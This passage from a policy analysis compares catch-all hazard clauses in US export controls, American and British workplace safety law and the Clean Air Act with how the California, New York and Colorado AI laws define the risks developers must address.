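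BIS sent another round of letters in April 2026. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that at least a handful of equipment makers had to halt certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, where officials believed the company might make China's most sophisticated chips. The recipients were believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, whose shares fell 3.1 to 5.8 per cent on the day of the report. One of Freifeld's sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales.

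### Speed and secrecy

These letters let the government act on a danger before it can write a rule. BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and published it eighteen months later, whereas a letter can stop shipments the day it arrives. Public debate beforehand would also give buyers time to stockpile. One of the two Hua Hong plants was believed to be under construction, and a licence requirement can't recover machines already installed there.

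A private letter also lets officials act on intelligence they can't publish. This solves part of the supplier's problem in the Norwegian example, although officials can't predict what will happen two years ahead either.

The same speed makes planning very difficult for companies. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published limits, but this gave it no protection. A company that receives no letter may be able to sell what a competitor can't, at least until BIS turns the restriction into a general rule. BIS did so after sending similar letters in 2022, but Freifeld reports that more recent restrictions have not always become regulations.

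Outsiders have even less information. The public learned of the H20 notice because Nvidia told its investors, and of the Hua Hong letters because two people spoke to a reporter. When BIS lifted the software restrictions after about six weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether the risk had fallen, whether officials had decided that a trade agreement was worth the risk, or whether the restrictions had been a bargaining chip from the start. Without seeing the letter or the evidence, they can't judge whether a case met the "unacceptable risk" test.

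Congress provides some check on BIS. A House committee released the licence records, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt report that the office concluded the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. However, the office can't make BIS enforce its rules.

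The argument for letting BIS act quickly is stronger than the argument for letting it keep its letters secret indefinitely. An urgent letter could expire after six months unless BIS replaced it with a published rule that left out any sensitive evidence. The government could still stop a shipment overnight, and companies would know how long they had to wait for a settled answer.

### What a developer could borrow

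Unlike a chip supplier, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to guess at the time of sale what a customer will do in two years, because it keeps receiving the customer's requests. If a customer signs up to write advertisements and later starts asking about missile guidance, the developer can notice the change and cut off access. The November rule's provision on later changes of use would therefore work well in a developer's policy. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in much the same position as the chip supplier, since it can't see or stop what people do with their copies.

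The duty to follow up red flags and the ban on self-blinding would also carry over. A policy could require staff to investigate when a customer's requests don't match its stated business, and forbid them from avoiding records that might reveal a dangerous use. A developer may promise some customers not to keep their requests, for privacy reasons, so it would need to decide in advance which checks it can still make.

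A developer could also copy the "is informed" notice. A safety officer who learned of an unlisted danger could tell the product team in writing that a certain use immediately requires approval, even if no one has drafted a threshold for it. The company could restrict the use without such a procedure, but a written one would bind colleagues who wanted to go ahead. The notice would need reasons and an expiry date to avoid the faults of the government's letters.

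Other parts would not transfer to a developer's framework. BIS can ask where a company is headquartered instead of how it will use a product, because its main concern is a few rival governments. An unforeseen dangerous use could come from a customer anywhere. BIS can also consult intelligence agencies and does not sell chips, while a developer that sends itself a notice loses revenue.

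## General-duty clauses in safety law

An export catch-all covers almost any product, but only when the buyer plans a listed use. The general-duty clause in US safety law, Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, lists neither products nor uses. It requires each employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm to its employees. These hazards can include machines, gases, hot weather and animals such as whales.

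The Act relies mainly on detailed standards, such as those for scaffolding and asbestos. The House committee behind the bill explained that the general-duty clause was for workers in circumstances so unusual that nobody had yet written a standard for them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, inspects workplaces and issues citations. An employer can contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body, and then in a federal appeals court. The fines are small, with a maximum of $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025.

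### What the government has to prove

A federal appeals court set out four elements in the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014):

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

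To prove the third element, the government only has to show that an accident would probably kill or seriously injure someone, not that an accident was likely. The risk of a rare disaster can therefore count if it is significant and doesn't depend on a freakish chain of events.

The fourth element draws heavily on *National Realty*, which the same court decided in 1973. A foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a dirt ramp, according to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a summary for law students. He jumped off, but the loader toppled onto him and killed him. The company already had a policy against riding on equipment. Everyone agreed that the practice was dangerous, so they disputed what else the company should have done.

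The court held that Congress had intended an achievable duty, so "free from" hazards meant free from preventable ones. A duty to eliminate every hazard would have made employers liable for almost every accident. The court also worried that inspectors could find a violation nearly anywhere. The government therefore had to specify the steps an employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. It had not done so for National Realty, and the company won.

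### What counts as "recognized"

A hazard qualifies if it is "known to the particular employer or generally known in the industry", according to a decision quoted in vLex's *Brennan v. Occupational Safety & Health Review Com'n*. An employer can therefore break the law over a danger it has never thought about if the rest of its industry knows about it, and it can't use its competitors' ignorance as an excuse when it has found a danger itself.

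A hazard can be "recognized" under the general-duty clause even if no one can see or smell it. In OSHRC's *Edgewood Construction Company*, a judge had thrown out a citation over a gas that had no detectable smell on the day in question, relying on a congressman's statement that the clause covered only dangers the human senses can detect. The Commission reversed him. In a case published by Justia, it also upheld a citation over airborne lead that inspectors had measured with monitoring tests at an Omaha smelting plant.

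Employers can also be expected to have specialist knowledge. Boeing tested a machine containing a pressure vessel without a barricade. The judge in OSHRC's *The Boeing Company, Wichita Division* called the danger "common engineering lore". Because Boeing employed trained engineers, he held it responsible for knowing what all such engineers would agree on.

The clause can therefore cover a hazard that Congress had never heard of in 1970, but only if the employer or its industry has since recognized it. In 2000 a doctor reported that eight former workers from a microwave popcorn factory in Missouri had a rare disease that scars the small airways of the lungs. Government scientists linked the disease to vapour from the butter flavouring, and especially to diacetyl, a chemical that regulators considered safe to eat. Once these findings were widely known, OSHA could have used the clause against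 popcorn makers without waiting the years it takes to write a standard for diacetyl. In the 1990s OSHA would have struggled to show that the industry recognized the hazard.

The refrigerator latch from the 1930 example would have been in the same position, because the clause depends on what employers and their industries know and doesn't directly require anyone to look for new dangers. The employer must use reasonable diligence to learn about conditions in its workplace, which is stricter than the knowledge standard in export law. A manager who never checks the machines can't plead ignorance of a missing guard. This duty helps much less when nobody knows that a familiar condition is dangerous.

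For AI, a clause with this wording would work best once someone had discovered the hazard. If a developer's tester found that a model could crash a stock market, the developer would then recognize the hazard, but its competitors might not unless the finding became general knowledge.

### A death at SeaWorld

On February 24, 2010, the trainer Dawn Brancheau was performing with Tilikum, a killer whale, at SeaWorld in Orlando. She lay on a platform just below the surface, and Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over. He pulled her into the pool instead and killed her.

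OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general-duty clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful violation. An administrative judge found the violation serious but not wilful, and reduced the fine to $7,000. SeaWorld appealed because the order would also require trainers to stay behind barriers or at a distance from the whales during shows.

SeaWorld argued that close contact was not a recognized hazard, because its training had brought the risk under control. The D.C. Circuit disagreed by a vote of two to one, and treated SeaWorld's precautions as proof that the company knew about the danger. SeaWorld let only experienced staff work near Tilikum, who had killed a trainer in Canada in 1991, and made guests stand five feet behind the pool wall. Its incident reports also described whales that bit trainers or pulled them under, sometimes without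 any of the warning signs staff had learned to look for.

This reasoning is fair to SeaWorld, which plainly knew of the hazard, but it also makes a citation easier to prove against companies that keep careful records. An AI developer that tested for a dangerous ability and wrote a frank report would give a regulator better evidence than one that never looked. For familiar hazards, the industry's knowledge offsets this, because a company can be cited for a hazard its competitors know about even if it doesn't. For a new hazard, the industry may have no such knowledge. The export guidance addresses part of the problem by warning companies not to "self-blind".

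SeaWorld also lost on feasibility. After Brancheau's death, it had stopped all performances in deep water and kept trainers away from Tilikum. It never argued that extending such measures to its other whales would hurt its profits.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented. He pointed out that football players tackle each other and racing drivers speed, yet the Department of Labor claimed no power to stop either. The Department said tackling is "intrinsic" to football, and Kavanaugh asked why close contact with whales was not just as intrinsic to SeaWorld's show. He relied on *Pelron*, a 1986 decision in which the Commission had refused to treat the normal activities of a dangerous industry as a recognized hazard. He believed that Congress had never meant to let the Department redesign sports and entertainment, and that other bodies, such as state legislatures, could act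 if a show was too dangerous.

The majority replied that SeaWorld had not raised the football comparison before the Commission, so the court didn't have to resolve it. It read *Pelron* more narrowly. The supposed hazard there was that a chemical might accumulate, which a plant using the chemical could never rule out, so the only remedy would have been to close the plant. SeaWorld, by contrast, could keep operating with its trainers at a safer distance from the whales. The majority also noted that OSHA regulates logging, roofing and firefighting even though they are dangerous by nature.

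The majority has the stronger argument about SeaWorld, since the company had already shown that it could run the show differently. But the majority left open Kavanaugh's good question about football. The clause contains no test for deciding which dangers are inherent in a product and which the maker could remove. The same dispute would arise if a legislature gave AI developers a similar duty of care. A developer could argue that answering almost any question is essential to a general-purpose model, and that a version with large gaps in what it answers would be a different product.

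### The heat cases

Most workplaces don't have whales, but many get hot. OSHA still has no federal heat standard, so it relies on the general-duty clause.

On August 1, 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker began his first day with a roofing company in Ohio, pushing pieces of old roof into a dumpster. The temperature was about 72°F (22°C) when he started at 6:30 a.m. and about 82°F (28°C) when he collapsed at around 11:40. His core temperature had reached 105.4°F (40.8°C), and he died three weeks later.

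In February 2019 OSHRC threw out the citation in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.*, again by two votes to one. The government had relied on a National Weather Service chart that combines temperature and humidity into a heat index with four warning levels. The crew had spent at most two of their five hours at the lowest level, "caution". The chart's warnings apply to prolonged exposure or strenuous activity, and the majority found proof of neither. The government's medical expert had added 7.5°F for direct sunshine but couldn't explain why he chose that figure.

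The majority also refused to treat the man's death as proof that the roof was dangerous. He had congestive heart failure and hepatitis C, which the company didn't know about, and disability law restricted what it could ask him. The foreman had given him the lightest job and encouraged everyone to use the ice, water, rest and shade.

Even if there had been a hazard, the government would have lost on the fourth element. It had proposed five precautions, including gradual adjustment to the heat and scheduled rest. The majority decided that these were alternatives, so the company needed only one, and found that the government had not proved that three were missing. The dissenting commissioner, Cynthia Attwood, would have upheld the citation.

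Everyone in the roofing business knows that heat can kill, but it was hard to decide how much heat is too much because the general-duty clause contains no number. A standard with a set temperature would have given both sides something to measure. A catch-all clause lacks this usual advantage of a threshold, even for well-known hazards.

The majority complained, in a passage quoted by the legal news site JD Supra, that the clause had become more of a "gotcha" and "catch-all" that often leaves employers confused. But the majority did not rule out heat citations. Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners* notes that the decision depended on a very specific set of facts, and that the Commission upheld a different general-duty citation the following Monday, in a case concerning a health company whose employee was stabbed to death by a client on a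 home visit.

OSHA did better at proving the hazard in five later heat cases against the US Postal Service, but the Commission still vacated the citations in four of them. According to Postal Times, OSHA had not shown that there was a feasible and effective remedy.

### How often OSHA uses the clause

General-duty violations make up a very small share of OSHA's citations each year, which Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* attributes partly to the four elements. For example, according to OSHA figures cited by the safety publisher MANCOMM, from April 2022 to December 2024 the agency conducted about 7,000 heat-related inspections, sent 1,392 letters alerting employers to hazards, and issued 60 general-duty citations, fewer than one for every hundred inspections.

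The low number could mean that most employers were doing enough, or that inspectors expected to lose. The letters suggest that inspectors often saw a problem but chose to warn the employer rather than bring a case they would have to prove. Those warnings may still do some good, since the programme removed about 1,400 employees from hazards, according to the same figures. The decided cases don't give a reliable success rate either, because employers that accept their citations never appear before the Commission.

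OSHA has tried to make its heat cases stronger. Its revised inspection programme lists what officers should look for, such as water, shade and time for new workers to adjust, and explains how to assess each element of a violation, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending*. A federal heat standard would make much of this unnecessary. The government's July 2026 agenda schedules one for October 2027, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Seven states already have their own heat rules, ISHN's *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* reports.

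### Fair notice

A court struck down Montana's "reasonable and prudent" speed limit because drivers couldn't tell what it required. The general-duty clause is also vague, but courts have narrowed it rather than strike it down as a whole. Some limit it to preventable hazards. In a 1981 case about a logging company, another appeals court applied the clause only where a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have known that the government's proposed precaution was required.

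Employers also have some procedural protection, because the government must specify which precautions it wants and can't switch to a new theory late in the case. OpenJurist's *Brennan v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* describes how the court in *National Realty* objected to new arguments made after the hearing, when the employer could no longer rebut them with evidence.

SeaWorld claimed it had no warning that it would need barriers. The D.C. Circuit answered that the company had itself taken similar measures after earlier incidents. California inspectors had also written in 2007, after an attack at SeaWorld's San Diego park, that only ending all interaction in the water could guarantee safety. But they had not issued a citation, and SeaWorld thought it could rely on that.

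The Commission's chairman, Heather MacDougall, wrote separately in the roofing case that "excessive heat" gave employers no fair notice. She asked whether it meant the heat index the judge had calculated by adding 15 degrees to the air temperature, the index from adding 10 degrees because the foreman said the roof felt that much hotter, or something else. She called the hazard a "moving target". Her criticism is persuasive for a mild morning in Ohio but would be much weaker on a 110°F (43°C) day, when no roofer could doubt that the heat was excessive.

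The fair notice requirement makes the clause more predictable by narrowing what it covers. Employers must be able to recognize both the hazard and the remedy, and a new danger may have no known remedy. If a similar clause covered AI and a developer discovered that its model could crash markets, a regulator would have to name a feasible precaution that a prudent developer would have taken. If the only such precaution was to withhold the model, the developer could cite *Pelron* and argue that this was equivalent to closing a plant.

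### The proposal to narrow the clause

In July 2025 OSHA proposed a rule, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause*, that adopts much of Kavanaugh's reasoning. Under the rule, employers wouldn't have to remove a hazard if the risky activity is integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation", the hazard can't be eliminated without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard in ways that don't change the activity's nature.

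OSHA bases its legal argument on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 2022 to block OSHA's rule that large employers require vaccination or testing for Covid-19. A regulator may therefore lose in court if it uses a broad catch-all clause for something large and new.

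The exemption is open-ended. OSHA lists six sectors, including motorsports, animal performance and combat training, but says the exemption is "not limited to" them. It leaves the key terms undefined and asks the public whether the list should be exclusive. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025) that the reasoning could extend to any occupation with inherent risks. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues instead that the proposal is narrow and that the strongly negative reaction comes from misunderstanding it.

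OSHA expects the rule to affect about 1,500 employees and save employers roughly $514,000 a year, which supports the narrow reading. But these estimates don't settle the dispute, because they are accurate only if OSHA correctly guessed which jobs the undefined words cover.

OSHA moved the comment deadline from September to November 2025 and received 865 comments. Public hearings on this and other proposals began on August 19, 2026, as OSHA (2026) had announced in June. None of the proposals was final at that stage, according to NASP's *Nothing Is Final Yet*.

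### Britain's general duty

In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid down a mountain onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, burying a school and killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Britain had detailed laws on work underground but almost none on the safety of waste heaps, although heaps had slid before. Villagers knew about the springs under the heap, and maps showed them, but Lord Robens, chairman of the state-owned National Coal Board, at first blamed a spring that he said nobody could have known about.

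Four years later the government asked Robens to lead a review of workplace safety law. In its 1972 report, his committee argued that the most basic defect of the system was "too much law". Britain had nine main groups of safety statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. Officials had added rules one problem at a time, so they were hard to follow, went out of date and left many workers without protection. The committee also thought that long lists of rules led people to see safety as the inspector's job. It wanted a short statement of general duties, with regulations and codes of practice beneath it.

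The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 followed this plan. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The American clause protects only employees, but section 3 of the Act imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business may put at risk, such as the children of Aberfan.

Courts already knew the phrase "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Board had not supported that stretch and pointed to the cost of supporting every roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.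 The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion.

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone each year, and a guard would remove that risk for ten years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth about £20,000 (0.001 × 10 × £2 million). Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the employer could refuse to pay £25,000 for it. Under *Edwards*, the employer would almost certainly have to pay, because £25,000 is not grossly more than £20,000. The employer could refuse if the guard cost £2 million, but courts have never fixed the point between those two prices at which refusal becomes lawful.

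### Whether the British duty reaches further

The British duty applies even if no one had recognized the hazard, and it requires less proof of danger. In a 1993 case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors had to show only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. The American commissioners in the roofing case said that a possibility of serious harm was not enough.

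Section 40 of the British Act also reverses the burden of proof. Once prosecutors show that people were exposed to a risk, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which concerned a young man who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that prosecutors need not identify exactly what the employer should have done. American prosecutors do have to identify this, which is why National Realty won. If the burden had been reversed in its case, the roofing company would have had to defend its precautions, though it could still have denied that the morning was dangerous.

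British law also requires employers and manufacturers to look for hazards. Regulations require employers to assess the risks of their work, and section 6 of the Act requires manufacturers of equipment for use at work to carry out any research necessary to discover risks. A maker of industrial refrigerators who had never considered the latch could breach that duty by not investigating. The British approach therefore covers some unforeseen hazards that the American clause misses.

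The general duty in British safety law does not cover unforeseeable risks. In *Chargot*, the House of Lords said the law is concerned with risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2011 that foreseeability matters to whether there is a risk. Older British law had a similar limit. The Supreme Court applied it that same year in a case about knitting workers who had lost some hearing at noise levels that official guidance had once treated as acceptable. Most of the justices judged the employers by the knowledge and standards of the time.

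The drawback of the wider duty is that an employer may not learn what was reasonably practicable until a criminal trial. Approved codes of practice reduce this uncertainty. An employer that departs from a relevant code has to show that it met its duty another way, so most will follow the code. But officials can write codes only for hazards they already know about, so employers have to rely on their own judgement for newer ones.

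### A duty to look for chemical hazards

United States law requires operators to look for hazards in one narrower field, accidental chemical releases. Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, covers sites that handle listed chemicals or "any other extremely hazardous substance". Operators must use appropriate methods to identify the hazards of a release. They must also run a safe facility and limit the damage if a release happens. Congress modelled the duty on the workplace clause but added the instruction to identify hazards.

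The Environmental Protection Agency also keeps a list of chemicals for which larger users must file a risk management plan. Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, was not on the list in April 2013, when a stockpile of it in West, Texas, caught fire and blew up, killing 15 people. The company that stored it had filed a plan for its ammonia, which was listed, but did not have to mention the ammonium nitrate. The general duty can cover an unlisted substance, but without a filing the agency may not know which sites to inspect.

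## Open and closed definitions of risk in AI law

A legislature that regulates AI has to decide which harms the law covers and what developers must do about them. It can limit its definition of harm to a fixed list or end it with a catch-all clause, and it can require anything from a published policy to reasonable care. Lawmakers have combined these choices in several ways since 2024.

| Law | Harms it covers | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
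|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (2024) | Three listed kinds, and others of comparable severity | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Vetoed |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Mass harm by three listed routes | Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Mass harm by two listed routes | Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Replaced in March 2026 |
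| New York, RAISE Act as rewritten in 2026 | The same as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado, AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in important decisions | Take reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Replaced in May 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act (2024) | Any systemic risk from the most capable models | Assess and reduce the risk | In force for these models |

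### California's open clause

Senate Bill 1047 would have given California something close to a general-duty clause for AI. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
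- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity".

Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

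The duty to assess went further than the American workplace clause, which applies only to hazards that the employer or its industry already recognizes. Because the fourth kind of harm was open-ended, a developer that tested only for weapons and cyberattacks would not have fulfilled the duty. The bill could therefore have covered an unforeseen hazard like the refrigerator latch if a reasonable assessment would have found it.

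It is less clear how a developer could have shown that its assessment was good enough. The bill also required a written safety protocol, with requirements objective and detailed enough for an outsider to readily check whether the developer had followed them. A developer can write such requirements for a biology test, but for "other grave harms" it could specify only how it would search for them, such as how many outside experts would examine the model and for how long.

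In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. The comparison with similar developers might have weakened the search for unlisted hazards, since a company that did little would have looked normal if the others also did little.

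The state's attorney general could have sought a fine for a first violation of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, or up to $20 million if that computation cost $200 million. The fine applied only if the violation had caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Anthropic asked for this change, and it stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent practices before harm was imminent. The final text gives the attorney general slightly more power than that, because it lists court orders as a separate remedy without the same condition. Still, a developer that never looked for unlisted hazards would have had little reason to fear a fine until one of them caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

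### How a court might have read "other grave harms"

Suppose engineers at a hydroelectric dam rely on a model's faulty calculations, and the dam collapses, killing thousands of people. The disaster involves no weapon or cyberattack, and perhaps no crime.

A court applying *ejusdem generis* would first have asked what the listed harms have in common. SB 1047 partly settled this by requiring an unlisted harm to be comparable in severity and to threaten public safety and security, and the dam would count on that reading.

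A court could have read SB 1047's catch-all clause more narrowly. The firearms law that the US Supreme Court considered in 2008 also named a common feature, a serious risk of injury, but the justices still excluded drunk driving because it was too unlike burglary and arson. A Californian judge who took the same approach might have excluded harm from an honest engineering mistake, because the first three harms in SB 1047 all involve weapons, attacks or criminal conduct. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Fischer* also supports the narrower reading, because the specific examples seem redundant if every grave harm counts.

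But SB 1047 needed its examples, because "comparable severity" means very little without a point of comparison. The examples supplied one, mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so the wider reading is more convincing. The clause would probably also have survived a vagueness challenge, although the firearms law did not, because courts tolerate more vagueness in a law that imposes civil fines than in one that sends people to prison.

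Developers would still have faced hard cases, such as a fraud that cost pensioners $600 million, which would be severe enough but might not count as a harm to "public safety and security". Commenters on the blog post *Guide to SB 1047* disagreed about how broadly courts could read that phrase. One thought a court could easily apply it to a scenario that the bill's defenders believed it didn't cover, while another was confident that judges would keep to the text.

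Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is the usual complaint about closed lists of hazards, applied here to models. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold by regulation, but not the $100 million minimum cost, so it could not have extended the bill to a cheaper model, however dangerous.

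### Three routes to a catastrophe

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has a closed definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model is "doing any of the following":

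- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The dam's collapse would not qualify, even if it killed thousands of people, because the model did none of these things. The definition also leaves out some familiar hazards. If criminals direct a model through each step of a cyberattack, their direction could count as human oversight, which would exclude the attack from the second route. SB 1047 expressly included attacks in which the model only gave people precise instructions.

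The third route is more open than it looks. It describes how a model escapes control but not what the model does next, so it would cover a disaster that nobody had imagined if a runaway model caused it. SB 53 has no similar provision for misuse by people.

SB 53's duties are also narrower than SB 1047's. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, but SB 53 contains no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. The legislature mentioned "due care" only in its findings, which explain why it passed the law and impose no duties.

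A developer can include more hazards in its framework than California requires, but it is doubtful that the state could punish the company for breaking a promise about the additional hazards. SB 53 defines a framework as the company's protocols for catastrophic risks, so a developer could argue that its promises about election interference, for example, are not legally part of the framework.

The closed definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the state learns. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and these include harm from a catastrophic risk. If a model contributes to mass deaths in a way the definition doesn't list, the developer has to report it only if it qualifies as a critical safety incident on other grounds, such as injury after a theft of the model's weights. The first accident of a new kind may therefore go unreported, though it would be the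 most useful for regulators to hear about.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "catastrophic risk". Only the legislature can add a fourth route to the definition of catastrophic risk. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the law's lack of "updateability" and argued that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce formal standards.

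### New York's general duty

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, combined a general duty with a closed definition of harm. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, it prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

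The second route covered more conduct than SB 53 does, since it included arson and sabotage as well as murder and theft. Because the duty was general, a developer would also have had to address a nerve agent that no one had yet invented or a crime committed in a new way. It would have had no duty to address harms outside both routes, such as the collapse of the dam.

Trade associations asked lawmakers to reject the bill, or the governor to veto it. Writing for NetChoice, which represents internet companies, Hedger (2025) argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that developers can't foresee every misuse of a technology with almost unlimited applications. He said that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" left developers unsure what the law required. He also thought the bill blamed the wrong party, since nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver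 speeds. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, also said that nobody could foresee every harm, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. It predicted that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York.

CCIA (2025), a computer industry association, argued that developers who publish their models' weights often have no contact with the people who use the models, and so cannot foresee or control what those people do.

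The bill largely dealt with the objection about unforeseen misuse. If a person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A truly unexpected use would have failed the second condition. CCIA's concern about published weights has more force, since a developer may foresee in general terms that someone will misuse its model but be unable to stop them after release.

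The complaint about vagueness is also stronger. The bill gave no figure for an unreasonable level of risk, and developers had no court decisions or codes of practice to consult. A one in a million chance of a billion-dollar disaster might be reasonable and a one in ten chance surely would not be, but developers would have had to guess where the line lay, and could have been fined $10 million for a first violation.

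Critics wanted different remedies. In a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), trade groups called the bill's liability standard "exceptionally broad" and also objected to its "rigid" pre-release procedures. Replacing a general duty with more detailed requirements would have addressed the first complaint but added to the rigidity.

Supporters replied that the bill asked for little new. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, told IAPP that developers had already promised safety plans and testing, and that New York was "holding them to even less than what they promised". Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the duty would give the public some recourse against companies that failed to protect it. A law that only requires a company to follow its own policy gives the public much less recourse if that policy is weak.

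### How New York dropped the duty

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She wrote in her approval message that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposed changes amounted to a complete rewrite, but legislative leaders strengthened them.

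The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repealed the earlier text and copied California's three routes. It has no ban on releasing a dangerous model and, as in California, mentions due care only in the findings. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The rewrite also removed some protection for developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it dropped the requirements of a "substantial factor" and a "probable consequence". A model now need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

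New York's law improves on California's in one respect that matters for new hazards. From 2028, a new state office must report every year on developments in AI safety and recommend any updates to the law. The office could recommend a fourth route but can't add one itself.

The amendment became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027. In November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Large developers have to register by the January 1 effective date.

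Illinois has also passed a law on the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that all three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It favours starting with transparency because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against detailed statutory safety requirements but a weak one against a general duty, which doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard and so goes out of date more slowly than a list of three routes.

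There is no federal equivalent yet. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for companies' internal controls under the White House accord of September 2026 are due by January 31, 2027. It is therefore too early to tell whether those standards will name hazards.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered ordinary decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It required companies that made or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act specified the type of harm but left open how it could come about. A company would have had to consider unexpected ways its hiring software might disadvantage older applicants, for example, but not dangers to their physical safety.

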